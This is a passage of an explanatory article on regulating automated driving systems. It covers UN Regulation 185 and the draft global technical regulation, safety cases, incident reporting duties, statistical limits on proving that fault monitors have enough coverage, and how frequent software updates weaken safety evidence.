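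According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and light four-wheeled vehicles. It binds countries that apply it under a 1958 agreement, including EU members, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a parallel text for parties to a 1998 agreement, including the United States, China and Canada. It has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into its own rules. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the two as sharing a technical foundation.

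*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) reports that the system must carry out a safe fallback when it needs one. An authorized party must also be able to switch the system off remotely, and the system must then stay off until it is authorized again. Guidance submitted to the UN forum in November covers driving in normal, critical and failure situations. The rules contain few numbers, and Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft global text. A developer therefore has to justify its own detection times, and an authority has to judge whether they are short enough.

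The draft says that when a collision is unavoidable, the system should aim to make it less severe. Uber's test car would not have met this goal, because its design ruled out full braking to reduce the severity of a collision.

In the safety case, the manufacturer must present claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It must also run an audited safety management system for as long as the vehicles are in use. The evidence must combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. UN News says that test environments, including virtual ones, must meet credibility criteria. These criteria matter for fault injection because some simulators make needless braking look harmless.

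Vehicles must record safety-related data. Manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, driving outside the ODD, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents and unauthorized modifications among the reportable events. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would clarify that reportable internal failures include lost redundancy, hardware failures that prevent the system from performing the whole driving task, and reduced computing capability. Reports of lost redundancy would be especially useful because an authority would learn about a failing backup before anyone is hurt.

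Governments are already discussing amendments, several of which concern problems described in earlier sections. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission has proposed leading SPIs and an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. The UK has suggested rules for what a vehicle should do when expected remote support does not arrive. It also points out that the text has no provisions for reactivating a system after a fault clears. Canada, Norway and others want a Level 3 car to stop if the person who should take over is not ready in time.

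The duty to report failed fallbacks also has gaps. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International noted that a manufacturer need not report conflicts with other traffic during the stop. A car that forces a lorry to swerve on its way to the hard shoulder would therefore not appear in the reports, provided that it reached the shoulder. The reports would then omit some of the best evidence against the claim that responses are safe where they occur.

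In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal rule requires a safety case. NHTSA asked for comments on the draft UN regulation in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A country that decides it can't adopt the text must explain why to the UN forum in writing. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until July 2027.

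### Can anyone prove that the monitors cover enough?

A safety case may claim that monitors detect at least 99% of dangerous faults. If engineers inject 299 randomly chosen faults and the monitors detect every one, they can be 95% confident that the claim is true. A claim of 99.9% requires 2,995 faults, again with none missed. Tests of that size are achievable, but the calculation assumes that the injected faults are a fair sample of the ones that will occur. Engineers can't draw a fair sample from an incomplete list of faults, and their list would have omitted one like Pony.ai's rounding error.

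Monitoring coverage does not have to be complete. If a type of fault occurs once in a million hours and monitors catch 99% of cases, one goes undetected every 100 million hours, which may be acceptable. SPIs near the top of the tree also help because they can reveal a problem without identifying its cause. For example, an increase in how often a fleet hits kerbs shows that something is wrong, even if nobody predicted that a new tyre would affect the steering.

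This makes surprises easier to find, but only after the cars have encountered them. The York method can't reveal all of them beforehand either, since it covers only the challenges that engineers think of, and Hawkins and Ryan Conmy had yet to test how well the resulting monitors work in operation. Its more modest benefit is that it links each monitor to a claim, so a reviewer can look for claims that have no monitor.

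### Does each update erase the evidence?

Suppose a fleet drives 100 million kilometres a year and receives new software every six weeks. Each version then drives about 11.5 million kilometres. Even if a version has no incidents, its own record is only enough to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below 26 incidents per 100 million kilometres. If the budget is one incident per 100 million kilometres, no version is in service long enough to show that it meets the budget.

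Developers reply that most of the evidence still applies after an update. For example, changing how the car handles construction zones does not affect the tests of the brake diagnostics. Wagner and Carlan propose a "live" safety case, in which software links each claim to its evidence and identifies the claims that a change affects. Engineers then repeat only the tests for those claims. The York method supports this with its trigger for unapproved software versions. The UN rules also assume that cars do not learn while driving, so all cars with the same version should have the same driving software.

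The reply is convincing for systems made of separate parts with clear boundaries. It is weaker for a large neural network, where retraining on construction zones can change how the network reacts to cyclists. In an end-to-end system, one model does everything from perception to decisions, so an update may affect every part. In October 2026, Japan raised related concerns about end-to-end systems, including the difficulty of reproducing their behaviour and tracing the causes of an accident. After each update to such a system, the developer has to repeat the whole set of behavioural tests and treat mileage from before the update as weak evidence.

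A Dutch proposal from the same month would rely more on the manufacturer's procedures. As GlobalAutoRegs describes it, authorities would oversee how the manufacturer manages its data, training, testing and changes, and would not have to approve each updated model again. This would let safety fixes reach cars quickly. But a well-run process can still produce a bad model, so monitoring after release would matter more.

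### Companies write their own cases

A company that wants to launch a service has an incentive to believe its own safety case. It also chooses the claims, runs most of the tests and sets the thresholds. Wagner and Carlan, whose employer helps developers build safety cases, acknowledge that regulators often receive incomplete and optimistic views of risk.

Outsiders can examine a safety case even if, as the usual argument goes, only the developer knows the system well enough to write it. UL 4600 provides for independent assessment, and under Regulation 185 an approval authority reviews the case before the vehicle goes on sale. According to Sidley, the draft global text also lets authorities demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. These checks depend on the reviewers' skill and access to data. The public usually has neither, as Tesla's redacted crash reports and Waymo's initial secrecy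 about its stoppages show.

A written safety case has an advantage over a general assurance of safety because it commits the company to claims that can turn out to be false. This works only if the company sets its thresholds before launch. If it tells an authority that more than 2.2 missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles would trigger a review, it can't later describe 2.5 as normal without explaining what changed. Publishing the thresholds and the results would let outsiders check the company's claims without seeing the source code.
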